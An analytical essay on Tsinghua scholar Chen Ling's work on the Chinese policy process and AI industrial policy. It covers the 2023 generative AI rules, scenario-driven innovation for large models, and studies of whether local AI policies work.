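# Chen Ling (陈玲) of Tsinghua University on AI industrial policy and governance in China

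## Chen Ling's career and place at Tsinghua

Chen Ling (陈玲) is a professor at the School of Public Policy and Management of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and directs the university's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance (CIDEG). Chen mainly studies the policy process in China, or how problems reach government, how officials draft options and bargain over them, and how the government makes and carries out decisions. Many of Chen's cases come from industrial policy, or government action to develop chosen industries or technologies through funding, procurement, standards or rules. In 2026 Chen published two papers on artificial intelligence, one about China's large AI model industry and the other about governing such models in healthcare.

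Two Chinese terms recur in this work. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual name for a large AI model, such as a language model, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. In Chinese policy writing, "scenario" (场景) usually refers to a real setting where people use a technology, such as reading scans in a hospital, though English readers may take the word to mean an imagined future.

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" document, a recent piece of industrial policy for AI. Researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) describe it in their report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), as a push to spread AI throughout society so that innovation and use drive each other. They also warn that the rapid spread of AI uses brings complicated governance problems. Chen's AI papers deal with both the promotion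 of AI and the governance problems that come with it.

### Posts and titles

Web pages give different ranks for Chen. The latest dated record is *国际科技创新中心指数 2025* (2025), by CIDEG and Nature Research Intelligence. It is the Chinese edition of the Global Innovation Hubs Index, which ranks cities each year by their strength in science and technology. Its credits list Chen as a professor at the School, director of CIDEG, chief scientist of the index and a council member of the Chinese association for science and technology policy research. China Daily's *Chinese cities post strong performance in 2025 global innovation index* (2025) reports that the index was released at Tsinghua on a Sunday, which was 16 November 2025, so the titles were current then.

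An undated Georgetown University profile, *Chen Ling*, lists Chen as associate professor and vice director of CIDEG. The profile must be older, so those titles are out of date. It gives her interests at the time as the policy process, science and technology policy, and high-tech industrial policy, and says she took part in a Georgetown research group on US–China business and trade. Tsinghua University's faculty list also gives her rank as professor. It says she has a Ph.D. but doesn't name the university that awarded it, though it does name one for many of her colleagues.

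CIDEG is a policy research centre with an office in the School's building. According to Tsinghua University's *Center for Industrial Developments and Environmental Governance* (2024), it opened on 27 September 2005, and the university made it an independent, university-level institute the next year. It studies industrial development, environmental governance and institutional transition, and Toyota sponsors it. The sponsorship is worth remembering when reading the centre's work on cars or energy, but it has no obvious bearing on a paper about medical AI.

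The Global Innovation Hubs Index is probably CIDEG's most visible product. The centre created it in 2020 with the publisher's research arm, then called Nature Research. The 2025 edition covers 113 large cities or metropolitan areas and ranks 12 smaller ones separately. Its score uses 30 indicators to combine research (30%), the innovation economy (30%) and an "ecosystem" of finance, openness and public services (40%). The index uses AI mainly as a measure of industrial strength. CIDEG and Nature Research Intelligence report that the area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao leads the world with 9,535 international patent applications in AI, and that AI lifted venture investment in San Francisco and San Jose by 111%. None of this measures how well a city governs AI. Beijing came third, and its municipal science commission, which the team thanks for support and suggestions, has an evident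 interest in the result.

*全球科技创新中心指数 2020* (2020), the first edition of the index by CIDEG and Nature Research, states in its introduction that the digital revolution needs better ways of innovating and "application scenarios" everywhere. The phrase "application scenarios" anticipates Chen's later work. The centre was already using it by 2020, but one sentence in a collective report is weak evidence of what Chen personally thought.

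### From the policy process to AI

The School's list of Chen's publications runs from 2000 to 2023 and begins with a paper on environmental trade barriers and the World Trade Organization. In the early 2000s Chen also wrote about research funding and alliances between firms and government. In 2005 Chen and Xue Lan, a senior Tsinghua scholar of public policy, reviewed how Western researchers had studied Chinese policymaking, and the policy process has been Chen's main subject since then. Chen's 2011 book, *Institutions, Elites and Consensus*, explains how officials and elites reach agreement, which has become Chen's best-known theme.

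Chen tested these ideas on very different decisions, including the approval of genetically modified rice, nuclear power, healthcare reform and giant infrastructure projects. Chen also returned repeatedly to high technology, publishing several papers around 2010 on integrated circuits (computer chips) and China's place in the international division of labour that produces them. Chen later studied whether subsidies and tax breaks for research lead firms to innovate more. In 2016 Chen and Barry Naughton, an economist who studies China, published a paper on the country's return to "techno-industrial policy", meaning industrial policy aimed at advanced technology.

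Chen came to AI through work on the digital economy. In 2020 Chen co-wrote a study of ride-hailing that proposed an "agile" model of regulation, a word Xue Lan also uses for AI. A 2021 paper treated "new infrastructure" as industrial policy for the digital age. Chen's 2022 papers include one on digital trust and another, with Xue and a third author, on algorithmic fairness and the governance of algorithms. In June 2023 Chen presented a conference paper on how financial technology and its regulators in China change together.

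No title on the list contains the words "artificial intelligence", though a paper on algorithms can easily be about AI. Chen's AI work is recent and follows twenty years of studying how governments choose between competing interests when they know too little. That background prepares Chen better to explain why a ministry supports one industry over another than to judge whether a particular model is safe.

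### Xue Lan and the Institute for AI International Governance

Xue Lan is a much more public figure in AI governance than Chen. In 2026, Pekingnology, a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese policy writing, introduced Xue as dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). As of November 2025, Xue co-chaired CIDEG's academic committee and chaired the expert committee of the innovation index for which Chen was chief scientist.

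Chen and Xue have written together for more than twenty years. They co-wrote 17 of the 62 papers and chapters on the School's list, starting with a 2003 article on creating world-class universities. Six of the 17 date from 2010. Xue also co-wrote three of Chen's four listed books; the exception is the 2011 book on consensus. Their shared subjects range from chips and nuclear power to marine plastic and the Yellow River, and only the paper on algorithms comes close to AI. Judging by the list, their long and close collaboration formed around Chinese policymaking in general. After 17 papers together they presumably agree about a good deal, but it would be a mistake to take Xue's statements about international AI risk as Chen's.

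I-AIIG has a dean, two vice deans, an academic committee and its own researchers. One vice dean is also deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which fits the institute's international work, much of it diplomacy among experts. In July 2026, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In September, I-AIIG took part in a session in New York during the UN General Assembly.

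I-AIIG also has a programme closer to Chen's interests. *Governance of the AI Industry and Industrial Applications* (2026) sets out research on why some sectors adopt AI faster than others, how AI changes the way industries innovate, and what regulators should do while the rules remain uncertain. The researchers combine case studies of firms with studies of whole regional clusters. They study both the growth of the AI industry and the adoption of AI by other industries, and ask whether existing models of how innovations mature and spread fit what they find. Their main example is autonomous driving, which raises questions of safety assurance, liability for accidents, coordination between regulators, and public trust. The programme also includes a project on "inclusive and prudential" supervision of new business models. The phrase is a common Chinese formula for letting new businesses grow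 while monitoring the risks.

Chen could plausibly have written parts of that agenda, but the institute's description of it does not name her. The 2025 index and the 2026 healthcare paper list only her School or CIDEG as her affiliation. She could still hold a post at I-AIIG, since academics often list only their main employer. But her documented connection to the institute is personal, through Xue and colleagues such as Liang Zheng, a professor at the School who sits on the index's committee and represents I-AIIG at events, so the institute's reports are evidence of its own position and not necessarily of hers.

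### State funding and influence

A government grant supported Chen and Kong Wenhao's 2026 healthcare paper, *生成式人工智能大模型的场景治理*. The acknowledgement lists the grant as project 2023ZD0121700, "Research on Risk Prevention and Governance Tools for New-Generation AI" (新一代人工智能风险防范与治理手段研究), under a national science and technology major project for AI. It does not include the project leader's name or Chen's role, so she may have run the whole project or only a small part of it.

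*科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), a draft call for proposals from a programme with almost the same name, gives an idea of how such funding works. The draft, which officials circulated for comment, specifies what researchers should study under each topic and sometimes what they must achieve. For example, a team working on AI in education would have to assess and predict students' learning results with at least 85% accuracy. Other topics are less strict, and under a heading on basic theory, applicants could choose the parts of the list that suited them. It is unclear whether Chen's project came under a strict or a looser topic, but a project on governance would be unlikely to have an accuracy target.

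The grant shows only that the state wanted research on AI risks and the tools for dealing with them, and was willing to pay for the project to which this paper belongs. It is weak evidence of influence, because governments fund much research that officials never use, and a grant made before the research exists cannot show that anyone acted on the findings. Better evidence would be a regulation that adopts a specific proposal, or testimony from someone present when the policy was discussed. The grant also does not prove that the state dictated the conclusions, although researchers working on an officially chosen topic have an obvious reason to present their results in a form officials can use.

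Kong's employer is arguably more interesting than the grant, because at publication Kong worked at the Institute of Market Economy of the Development Research Center, the State Council's own think tank. One of the two authors was therefore already inside the government's advisory system. Chen and Kong's connection may go back some years, since a "Kong W. H.", presumably the same person, wrote with Chen in 2022 about how experts took part in decisions during the COVID-19 crisis. Chen has also written directly for policymakers. Tsinghua University lists two "high end think tank" policy reports with Xue from 2022, one on access to scientific data and papers and the other on coordinating environmental policy. These are real channels to officials, but their existence does not show what advice officials received or whether they listened.

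### Where to find Chen's own view

Several academics share the name Chen Ling, and "Chen L." in an English-language journal could be any of thousands of people. The safest way to identify Tsinghua's Chen Ling is by the Chinese name 陈玲 together with the Tsinghua School of Public Policy and Management, both of which the healthcare paper lists for its first author.

Signed academic work is the most reliable guide to what Chen thinks. The 2011 book is the clearest evidence, since Chen wrote it alone. For co-authored papers, we can rarely tell who contributed which idea, though author order and the choice of corresponding author (the one who answers for the paper) help a little. Chen is the second of three authors on a 2013 paper about the behaviour of local governments, but is the corresponding author. Chen was at least prepared to sign what a joint paper says, which is enough for most purposes.

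Institute reports are much less direct evidence of Chen's views. Chen was chief scientist of the 2025 index, but there were also a chair, 14 other committee members and a core team of eight, so a judgment about, say, Hangzhou's AI companies could have come from any of them. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft report on global AI governance and China's approach to it, is no evidence of Chen's opinions, because its byline lists only I-AIIG and Alibaba Group, a company that develops large models.

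Scholars can be at their plainest in interviews and newspaper articles, where they leave out the academic apparatus and say what they would do, but what they say also depends on the outlet and the timing. Chen's May 2022 article about drawing on global resources for innovation appeared in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, where a scholar is unlikely to dispute policy. A long interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper, on disputes over industrial policy and the future of the digital economy, may be a better guide to Chen's general outlook. It dates from 12 June 2023, two months before China's rules on generative AI services came into force.

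## How Chinese policy is made, and the 2023 generative AI rules as a test

When Chinese ministries disagree, the government can pick the best proposal or settle on a compromise they can all accept. Chen, Zhao Jing and Xue Lan examined this choice in 择优还是折衷, a 2010 article in *Management World* that Tsinghua University lists in English as "Making a Competitive Selection or a Compromise?" They proposed a "consensus-centered model" of how China made policy during its economic transition.

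The same three authors used healthcare reform as their case in a conference paper that April, "Pick-winner or Mixed together?" For example, if one ministry wants to give money to public hospitals and another wants to spend it on insurance for patients, the government could back one of them or do some of each. Both ministries could accept the mixture, though neither would have designed it.

Chen had worked towards this idea for several years. A 2006 article and a 2008 chapter for the OECD both use the phrase "negotiation network" in their titles, and the chapter applies it to industrial policy. The 2011 book, *Institutions, Elites and Consensus* (制度、精英与共识), offers a general framework for explaining the Chinese policy process. Roughly, institutions determine who takes part, elites argue, and a decision can go ahead once they agree.

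Chen's best-known article in English, *An institutionalized policy-making mechanism* (Chen and Naughton, 2016), examines the Chinese government's return to direct intervention in particular industrial sectors. Chen and Naughton date this change to 2003 and find that it came in two successive waves. They also introduce a general four-phase model of Chinese policymaking. Their main claim is that the process has become more institutionalised, meaning that decisions increasingly follow regular steps and depend less on whichever leader takes an interest.

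Sebastian Heilmann and Oliver Melton describe such steps more concretely in *规划：中国政策过程的核心机制*, an article on planning. In their account, central and local officials repeatedly consult, draft, try out, evaluate and adjust a plan, so the bargaining continues after the government publishes a document. They also see a change from 2003, when the government began to improve its planning system.

The new policy, as Naughton (2021) describes it in *The Turning Point*, was a fifteen-year science and technology programme that the government adopted in 2006. It emphasised "indigenous innovation" and funded sixteen "megaprojects". It started small, but officials quickly increased the funding after the global financial crisis hit at the end of 2008.

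Chen and Naughton conclude that the structured process helped the government become substantially more interventionist, which may surprise readers who expect consensus to produce timid policy. This is possibly because sixteen megaprojects give many agencies something to run, and adding a project is easier than leaving a ministry without one. If so, the need for agreement makes policy less selective without making it less ambitious. This explanation is speculation, though it fits the title of the 2010 article well.

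Heilmann and Shih offer a rival explanation for the same change in *The Rise of Industrial Policy in China 1978-2012*. They credit a core group of advocates who ran large research projects and drafted programmes during the 1990s, drawing partly on exchanges with Japan. The group's agenda came to dominate the top policymaking bodies under Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, China's leaders in the 2000s. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a coalition can supply ideas that a regular process then turns into policy. But in Heilmann and Shih's account, one side won and may not have needed everyone else to agree.

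*Manipulating Globalization* (2018), a book on how bureaucrats influence business in China, covers similar ground but is by a different Ling Chen.

### Why agreement can weaken a policy

In consensus decision-making, the government decides only once the agencies and elites involved have agreed. Agreement here means that everyone who could hold up the proposal is willing to let it pass, even if they dislike it.

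Under top-down command, a leader can hear the same objections and go ahead anyway. Bargaining is harder to separate from consensus because agencies usually reach agreement by bargaining, but it can also end with a clear loser or no agreement. Political scientists often describe China as "fragmented authoritarianism", a system in which ministries and local governments with overlapping powers have to bargain with one another.

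Zhou Xueguang and Lian Hong show how this can happen in *政府内部上下级部门间谈判的一个分析模型* (2011), which models environmental policy as a game between a provincial office and a city office below it. The province chooses between routine administration and a campaign. The city then chooses between formal negotiation, informal negotiation and "quasi-exit", where it more or less stops negotiating. During a campaign, the city's best response is quasi-exit, so the province meets no open refusal even though the two offices haven't reached consensus.

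The argument that consensus leads to compromise, delay or vague wording can be reconstructed in five steps, though Chen may not divide it this way:

1. Agencies have different jobs, so they prefer different policies.
2. Each agency controls something the others need, such as money, information or the staff to carry out the policy.
3. Leaders therefore wait for the agencies to agree before they decide.
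4. A proposal that is best overall can fail because it is bad for one agency whose agreement is necessary.
5. The agencies then combine their proposals, put off the decision, or find words that each of them can interpret in its own way.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Chen developed the theory before Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, and power has become much more centralised since then. Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2023) argue that the ultimate aim of technology and industrial policy has also moved from economics to security. A leader who cares enough about security can presumably overrule a ministry worried about growth.

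But a leader can't settle every clause, and ministries still write most of the text. Jiang Xiuhai (2025), who studies how one department leads the drafting of a policy that involves several, quotes a 2019 party decision calling for better coordination so that departments' policies don't cancel each other out. Jiang adds that central and local governments have merged departments and set up temporary coordinating bodies for this purpose. Chen has studied such bodies too, in a 2012 conference paper on the leading group for science and education and a 2015 chapter on top-level leading groups. Centralisation has probably reduced the number of people who can block a policy, but it is unlikely to have reduced that number to one.

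Another objection is that agreement among equals may be the wrong thing to aim for. Wei Chen and Shiping Tang compare high-speed rail with conventional cars in *When China’s Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn’t*, published by The East is Read. They argue that rail succeeded because the Ministry of Railways could centralise procurement, set standards and bargain with foreign suppliers, while the car industry struggled for decades. The consensus model describes how the government decides, not how it should, so this argument doesn't refute it. The car industry may even illustrate the drawbacks of deciding by consensus.

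Wang Shaoguang and Fan Peng, who also studied healthcare reform, are more positive about broad participation. In *政策研究群体与政策制定*, they found that the group of policy researchers taking part had grown much larger, and that its members had complementary knowledge. They think this improved the quality and efficiency of decisions. If nobody knows which proposal is best, a mixture could well be better than any single one, so a compromise isn't necessarily a failure.

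My main worry about the theory is how to test it, because almost any long policy document looks like a compromise in hindsight. A fair test needs a case where we know what one agency wanted on its own and can compare that with the policy produced after other agencies joined.

### From the April draft to the July Measures

China's rules on generative AI come close to such a case. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that manages online public opinion, published a draft by itself on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved the final text on 23 May. On 10 July, the CAC and six other agencies jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August.

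Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, compares the two versions article by article and finds a sharp turn towards innovation. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reports much the same, and adds the change to the retraining rule. These are the main differences:

| Subject | April draft | July Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Applied to development as well as use | Exempt organisations that don't offer a service to the public in China |
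| Accuracy of output | Providers must ensure that content is true and accurate | Providers must make content more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Providers must fine-tune the model within three months | No three-month deadline, and other remedies are possible |
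| Inspections | Providers must submit information on data and algorithms | Providers must explain these when regulators ask |
| Overreliance | Providers must protect all users | Providers must protect minors |

The change on accuracy was probably the most important. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or make things up, and no developer knew how to stop it completely. On a strict reading, the draft would have made every chatbot in China illegal. The final wording lets a provider comply by making reasonable improvements.

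The agencies also added a chapter on development, promising to encourage shared computing power and open up public data. But they tightened some rules too. Developers must now use lawfully sourced foundation models (general models that others build on) as well as lawfully sourced data, and regulators can take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. The agencies dropped a clause requiring providers to check users' identities, but this may change little, because the Cybersecurity Law already requires something similar.

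The Measures still demand a lot from a company with a public chatbot. The chatbot's output must reflect "core socialist values" and must not call for the overthrow of the state, incite ethnic hatred or contain pornography. The company must take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information in its training data. It must write clear rules for the people who label data, train them, and check samples of their work. It must also label AI-generated content, handle complaints, and stop and remove any illegal material it finds. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must file the algorithms with the authorities. By the end of 2024, providers had registered 302 generative AI services with the CAC.

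Several parts of the text are vague in the way the theory predicts. The agencies say that development and security both matter and that they will regulate services differently by class and grade, but they leave the details for later. Asia Society points out that the Measures group companies that build models with companies that build applications on those models, calling them all "providers", and give no separate rules for open-source models. Vagueness has other possible causes, though. For example, a regulator may leave gaps in its rules for a new technology because it doesn't yet know what to put in them.

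Some of the detail came in February 2024, when a national standards committee published security requirements that Kawashima treats as the working guide to the Measures. Developers must check each source of training data and can't use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also filter all the data by keyword. So the CAC's concerns remained in technical documents that get much less attention than the Measures.

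### Does consensus explain the change?

Tsinghua's list of Chen's work includes nothing about the Measures, and Chen doesn't appear to have applied the theory to them. The following illustrates how the theory might apply.

The weak economy is the least satisfying explanation. Kawashima connects the Measures to an earlier reversal in competition policy. Regulators cracked down on internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent in 2021, then eased off from about spring 2022 after share prices fell and the zero-Covid policy hurt growth. This helps explain why leaders would welcome a more permissive rule in 2023, but it can't easily explain why the CAC published such a strict draft a year after the downturn, or why the agency changed course within six weeks.

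Expert criticism explains the details much better. About two weeks after the draft came out, Baidu's vice president Wu Mengyi told a conference at Renmin University that the accuracy requirement conflicted with how generative AI works. Wu wanted regulators to concentrate on illegal uses at first. Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT, similarly objected to demanding truth from all training data and output. These are the clauses that the CAC softened. According to Zhu Xufeng's study of experts in Chinese social policy, *中国社会政策变迁中的专家参与模式研究*, how experts take part depends on technical knowledge and on how closely the people who stand to lose from a change are tied to policymakers. Generative AI surely counts as technical, so experts should have had a good chance to influence the rules.

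However, CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the seven agencies that signed the Measures. Cheng may have been speaking as an expert, for the ministry, or both. In China the two explanations overlap, because many experts work for agencies that have to agree.

The best evidence for consensus is which agencies signed the Measures. The number alone proves little, since earlier rules also had several signatories. Four agencies had issued the rules on recommendation algorithms, and the CAC, the industry ministry and the police had issued the rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar content. For generative AI, the National Development and Reform Commission, the science ministry, the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator joined those last three. At least the first two of the new signatories have an obvious interest in AI development.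 The Measures also have a new clause under which each agency regulates within its own area, and they cite the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, which the draft did not.

Kawashima infers from this that developers and other agencies objected strongly, and reads the Measures as a balance between competing interests inside the party and government. I find this convincing, because the agencies interested in growth got an exemption for research and a chapter on development, while the CAC kept its control over political content. Consensus therefore explains the overall shape of the Measures better than economic pressure or expert criticism does, although the experts probably decided which clauses were cut.

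An order from above could also have produced the same text. On 28 April, between the draft and the final version, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI, an environment for innovation, and the prevention of risks. Judging by the timing, Kawashima thinks it likely that the Politburo set this line with the change from the draft to the Measures in mind. If the leadership had told the CAC to relax the rules, no other agency would have needed to persuade it. The CAC also approved the new text only 13 days after comments closed, which looks more like command than consensus. The joint publication came another seven weeks later. The other agencies may have spent that time negotiating, or they may just have been slow to sign.

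## Industrial policy for large models

The 2023 Measures promise shared computing power and public data, which would help companies build large models. Li Shaoshuai and Chen Ling are more interested in how companies use the models. In *Research on the mechanism and practical path of context driven innovation* (2026), they argue that particular scenarios can reshape the whole industry, from the models to the supply chain. ("Context driven" is the journal's translation of 场景驱动, or "scenario-driven".) Li, the first author, is an assistant researcher at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management and at CIDEG. Chen is the corresponding author.

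Scenario-driven innovation means developing a technology and using it at the same time, in the setting where people need it. Li and Chen distinguish it from three other kinds of innovation. Technology-driven innovation runs in a line from the laboratory to the market, and demand-driven innovation runs in a line from customers' requests to a product. Data-driven innovation is a cycle in which a company collects data, analyses it and makes decisions.

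The difference between scenarios and demand is smaller than this suggests, since most software companies revise their products in response to customer complaints. The useful part of the idea is probably that a scenario includes much more than a customer's request. A developer helping a hospital read scans, for example, also has to deal with awkwardly formatted records and rules about who signs the diagnosis.

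Li and Chen's contribution is to apply an existing general theory to large models. They cite a 2022 article on the theory by Yin Ximing and colleagues.

### The four links

Li and Chen divide the mechanism into four links. The first is strategy: a national goal or an organisation's mission directs effort towards some problems and away from others. Suppose the government wants manufacturers to waste less, and a maker of phone parts wants to catch scratched casings before they leave the plant. (Factory inspection is only an illustration here, not one of Li and Chen's cases.)

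The next step is to identify and classify scenarios. "Manufacturing" is too broad to be a scenario, but finding scratches on metal casings is narrow enough. A company could then compare this task with other inspection jobs by asking how many pictures of defects it has for each and what a missed defect would cost. Chen and Kong also use classification in their healthcare paper, but for governance.

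The third link is a change in the industry architecture, which is the way an industry divides and connects its technologies, organisations and supply chain. The model developer might fine-tune a general model on the plant's pictures and run it on a computer beside the production line because a remote server is too slow. Its engineers would have to work with the plant's inspectors, and the camera maker would have to supply images in a form the model can use.

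The last link is the effect on innovation, where the argument is most likely to fail. With luck, the plant misses fewer scratches and the developer learns something it can sell to other factories. But if every factory's defects are different, the developer ends up consulting for one plant at a time, and little knowledge spreads across the industry. A small, conventional vision system might also do the job, which would make a large model unnecessary.

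### Technology, organisations and supply chain

Li and Chen illustrate the last two links with six cases, two for each part of the architecture. The technology cases are OpenAI's GPT models and Spark, a model from the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek. Users wanted models that could handle text, images and sound together, and developers responded with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from human and machine feedback (rewarding the model for answers that people or other models rate highly). iFlytek also now customises Spark for very narrow uses, keeps adding engineering work and monitors the results, rather than just optimising one model. Li and Chen report that these changes made Spark generalise better in education and materials science.

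GPT is an odd example for this argument. OpenAI is American, so Chinese scenario policy can't explain its success, and a technology-driven account would also predict its training methods. iFlytek's narrow customisation is much better evidence that uses shape the technology.

The organisational cases are Tongyi, from Alibaba, and Zidong Taichu, a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Li and Chen describe a "dual transformation" of organisations, apparently towards commercial uses and towards national missions. Alibaba brought departments together and built an online community of developers around its models. The Institute of Automation worked with Huawei, Alibaba and JD.com on Chinese hardware and software, with specialist teams doing "organised" research for national purposes.

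For the supply chain, Li and Chen compare Tencent's Hunyuan with Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan. Tencent offers open platforms on which partners can build models for their own fields. Baidu provides every layer itself, from its Kunlun chips and software framework to the model and applications. Li and Chen count both approaches as integrating the supply chain, but they are nearly opposite ways to organise an industry. The two cases don't show whether officials should support a few companies that do everything or many that specialise.

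The evidence also depends heavily on what the companies say about themselves. Li and Chen interviewed people at the organisations, tried the products and wrote up their experience. They also collected 199 public items, 100 of them from official websites and social media posts by the organisations. In the tables matching claims to sources, they cite interviews only twice, once for Spark and once for Tongyi. They cite only the social media material for the claim that Zidong Taichu achieved independent innovation.

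Cases like these can show how a mechanism might work, but not how often it does. All six models come from large, well-known organisations, and Li and Chen don't compare them with a developer that worked closely with users and failed, or one that ignored users and succeeded. The cases are also getting old. Li and Chen last revised the paper in March 2025 and give GPT-4o as an example of the technical frontier. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, the government had set targets for the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

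### Scenarios and subsidies

A subsidy for research or computing power makes a model cheaper to build, whoever ends up using it, while scenario-driven policy provides a user. For example, a city could let AI companies test their software in public hospitals, give them access to suitable data, and buy the product if it works. A company needs this help if it has a good model but no customers. If it already has plenty of customers and only lacks chips, it would rather have the subsidy.

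The two policies also fail in different ways. A bad subsidy leaves servers idle, while a bad scenario project produces a demonstration that officials show to visitors but nobody else uses. Under scenario policy, officials can also decide which company gets into the hospital first, and they could favour local firms with good connections.

In practice, governments support both scenarios and computing power. In July 2022, the science ministry and five other agencies called for a shift from "providing policies" and "providing projects" to "providing opportunities" in their *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation*. They wanted local governments and leading companies to regularly publish lists of scenarios for AI companies, and named machine-vision inspection as a priority in manufacturing. But they also told local governments to lower the cost of computing through vouchers and shared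 facilities. Li and Chen include more computing power among the needs that scenarios create, so they presumably don't see the two policies as alternatives.

In the 2022 document, the agencies described technology supply and scenario demand "evolving together", which is very close to Li and Chen's definition. Li and Chen's abstract also repeats the agencies' aims of solving problems of application and industrialisation and better supporting high-quality development. If there was any influence, it more likely ran from the agencies to the paper.

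### The 2017 plan and "AI Plus"

China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017. *Quantitative Research on the Correlation and Regional Differences* (Zhao, 2025) summarises its three steps. By 2020, China's AI technology and applications were to keep pace with the world's most advanced. By 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory, lead the world in some technologies, and use AI as the main driver of industrial upgrading. By 2030, it was to lead the world overall in AI theory, technology and applications and become a major centre of AI innovation.

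Most of these goals compare China with other countries. The State Council's main targets in "AI Plus", formally the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), are instead about how widely people in China use AI. The State Council wants new smart devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and wants China to have an "intelligent economy" and a "smart society" by 2035. AI Plus covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

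"AI Plus" lists the two kinds of support separately. One item covers chips and computing power, and another covers public funding and procurement. A third covers planned guidelines for developing scenarios, evaluations of how open they are, incentives, and rules that tolerate failed trials. Scenario policy is therefore one part of Chinese industrial policy for AI and does not replace the rest.

There is no evidence that Chen influenced either document. The State Council issued "AI Plus" six months before the journal published the paper, and the 2017 plan came out long before that. Officials could have seen a draft, but the 2022 document already explains the resemblance.

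Scenario policy has grown since then. In November 2025, Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025) reported that the State Council's General Office had chosen 22 fields in which to open up scenarios, which the guideline defines as specific situations for testing new technologies, products and business models. In its plan to implement the guideline, Beijing's municipal government aims for at least 15 nationally significant scenarios, 100 municipal demonstrations and 200 new technologies or products in real use by 2028. One problem with such easily counted targets is that a city can reach 100 demonstrations without any of them spreading to other users.

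### What local policies contained

Zhao's study gives a better idea of what governments were doing before "AI Plus". Zhao searched a legal database for AI policies from January 2007 to August 2023 and found 11 central and 84 local texts. Of the local texts, 47 came from eastern China and only six from the northeast. Zhao sorted policy tools into supply tools, such as funding, talent, infrastructure and shared resources; demand tools, such as pilots, procurement and joint projects; and environment tools, such as plans, standards and laws.

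To measure how closely two ideas are connected, Zhao used the Jaccard coefficient, the number of sentences that mention both ideas divided by the number that mention at least one. If 100 sentences mention companies or procurement and two of them mention both, the coefficient is 0.02, which is the figure for western China. In the other three regions it rounds to zero.

Zhao concludes that local governments relied mainly on supply tools to achieve technological leadership and industrial transformation, and recommends more procurement from AI companies. This suggests that the shift to "providing opportunities" hadn't gone very far by 2023. In the east, however, the tool most closely connected with industrial transformation was a demand tool, cooperation between different organisations (0.10), followed closely by shared resources (0.09).

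Zhao's categories split up scenario policy. Pilots count as demand tools, the planning of application scenarios counts as an environment tool, and "innovation scenarios" appear under the goal of industrial transformation. The study therefore can't show how common scenario policy was. It also measures policy text rather than spending, and a city may spend heavily on a subsidy that it describes in one sentence.

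### Whether policy works

Li Yan and Sun (2026), in *Future Industrial Policy and Artificial Intelligence Development*, come closer to measuring an effect. They follow 284 Chinese cities from 2009 to 2023 and compare those that adopted a policy for "future industries" with those that hadn't. Future industries are advanced sectors at an early stage, such as quantum computing, humanoid robots and generative AI.

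Their method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in cities that adopt a policy with the change in cities that don't. The equation is:

$$AI_{it} = c + \beta D_{it} + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\alpha_j X_{j,it} + \gamma_i + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $AI_{it}$ is the number of AI companies in city $i$ in year $t$, and $D_{it}$ is 1 once the city has a policy and 0 before. The $X$ terms are five controls, including income and high-speed rail. The term $\gamma_i$ accounts for lasting differences between cities, $\theta_t$ accounts for changes that affect every city in the same year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. The policy's estimated effect is $\beta$.

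Li and Sun find a positive effect, which they attribute to more patent applications, more new companies and a larger share of public spending on science. The effect isn't statistically significant in the first two years, which is plausible because companies take time to set up. The finding holds up in many checks. For example, they find no significant effect when they date the policy one year too early, and their estimates centre on zero when they assign the policy to cities at random 1,000 times. They also get positive results when they use AI patents or internet searches instead of company numbers.

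The main difficulty is that cities choose whether to adopt these policies. Cities with a policy had on average more than twelve times as many AI companies as the others. The method allows for this gap but assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the policy. Li and Sun found little sign of different trends in the five years before adoption. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't rule out that cities announced a policy just when they expected their AI industry to grow quickly.

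The measure of AI is also rough. Li and Sun count a company if its registered business includes terms such as chips, sensors or speech recognition, so a firm could become an "AI company" by changing its registration after the city announces support. They find significant effects in eastern cities and in cities with less AI but not in the rest, which doesn't prove that the effects differ between these groups.

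Li and Sun count any document with "future industries" in its title as a policy, whether it offers scenarios, grants or just encouragement. This is the biggest limit on using their findings to assess Li and Chen's argument. One channel Li and Sun identify, public spending on science, is closer to the subsidies that scenario policy is supposed to complement. Ding Ziyi (2025), in *人工智能政策提升企业智能创新能力的机制研究*, likewise finds that AI policies helped listed companies innovate through easier finance, more research spending and more skilled staff. Li and Sun also cite research on wind-power companies in which supply policies increased innovation while demand policies reduced it. Wind turbines are very different from language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a guaranteed user makes a company more inventive.

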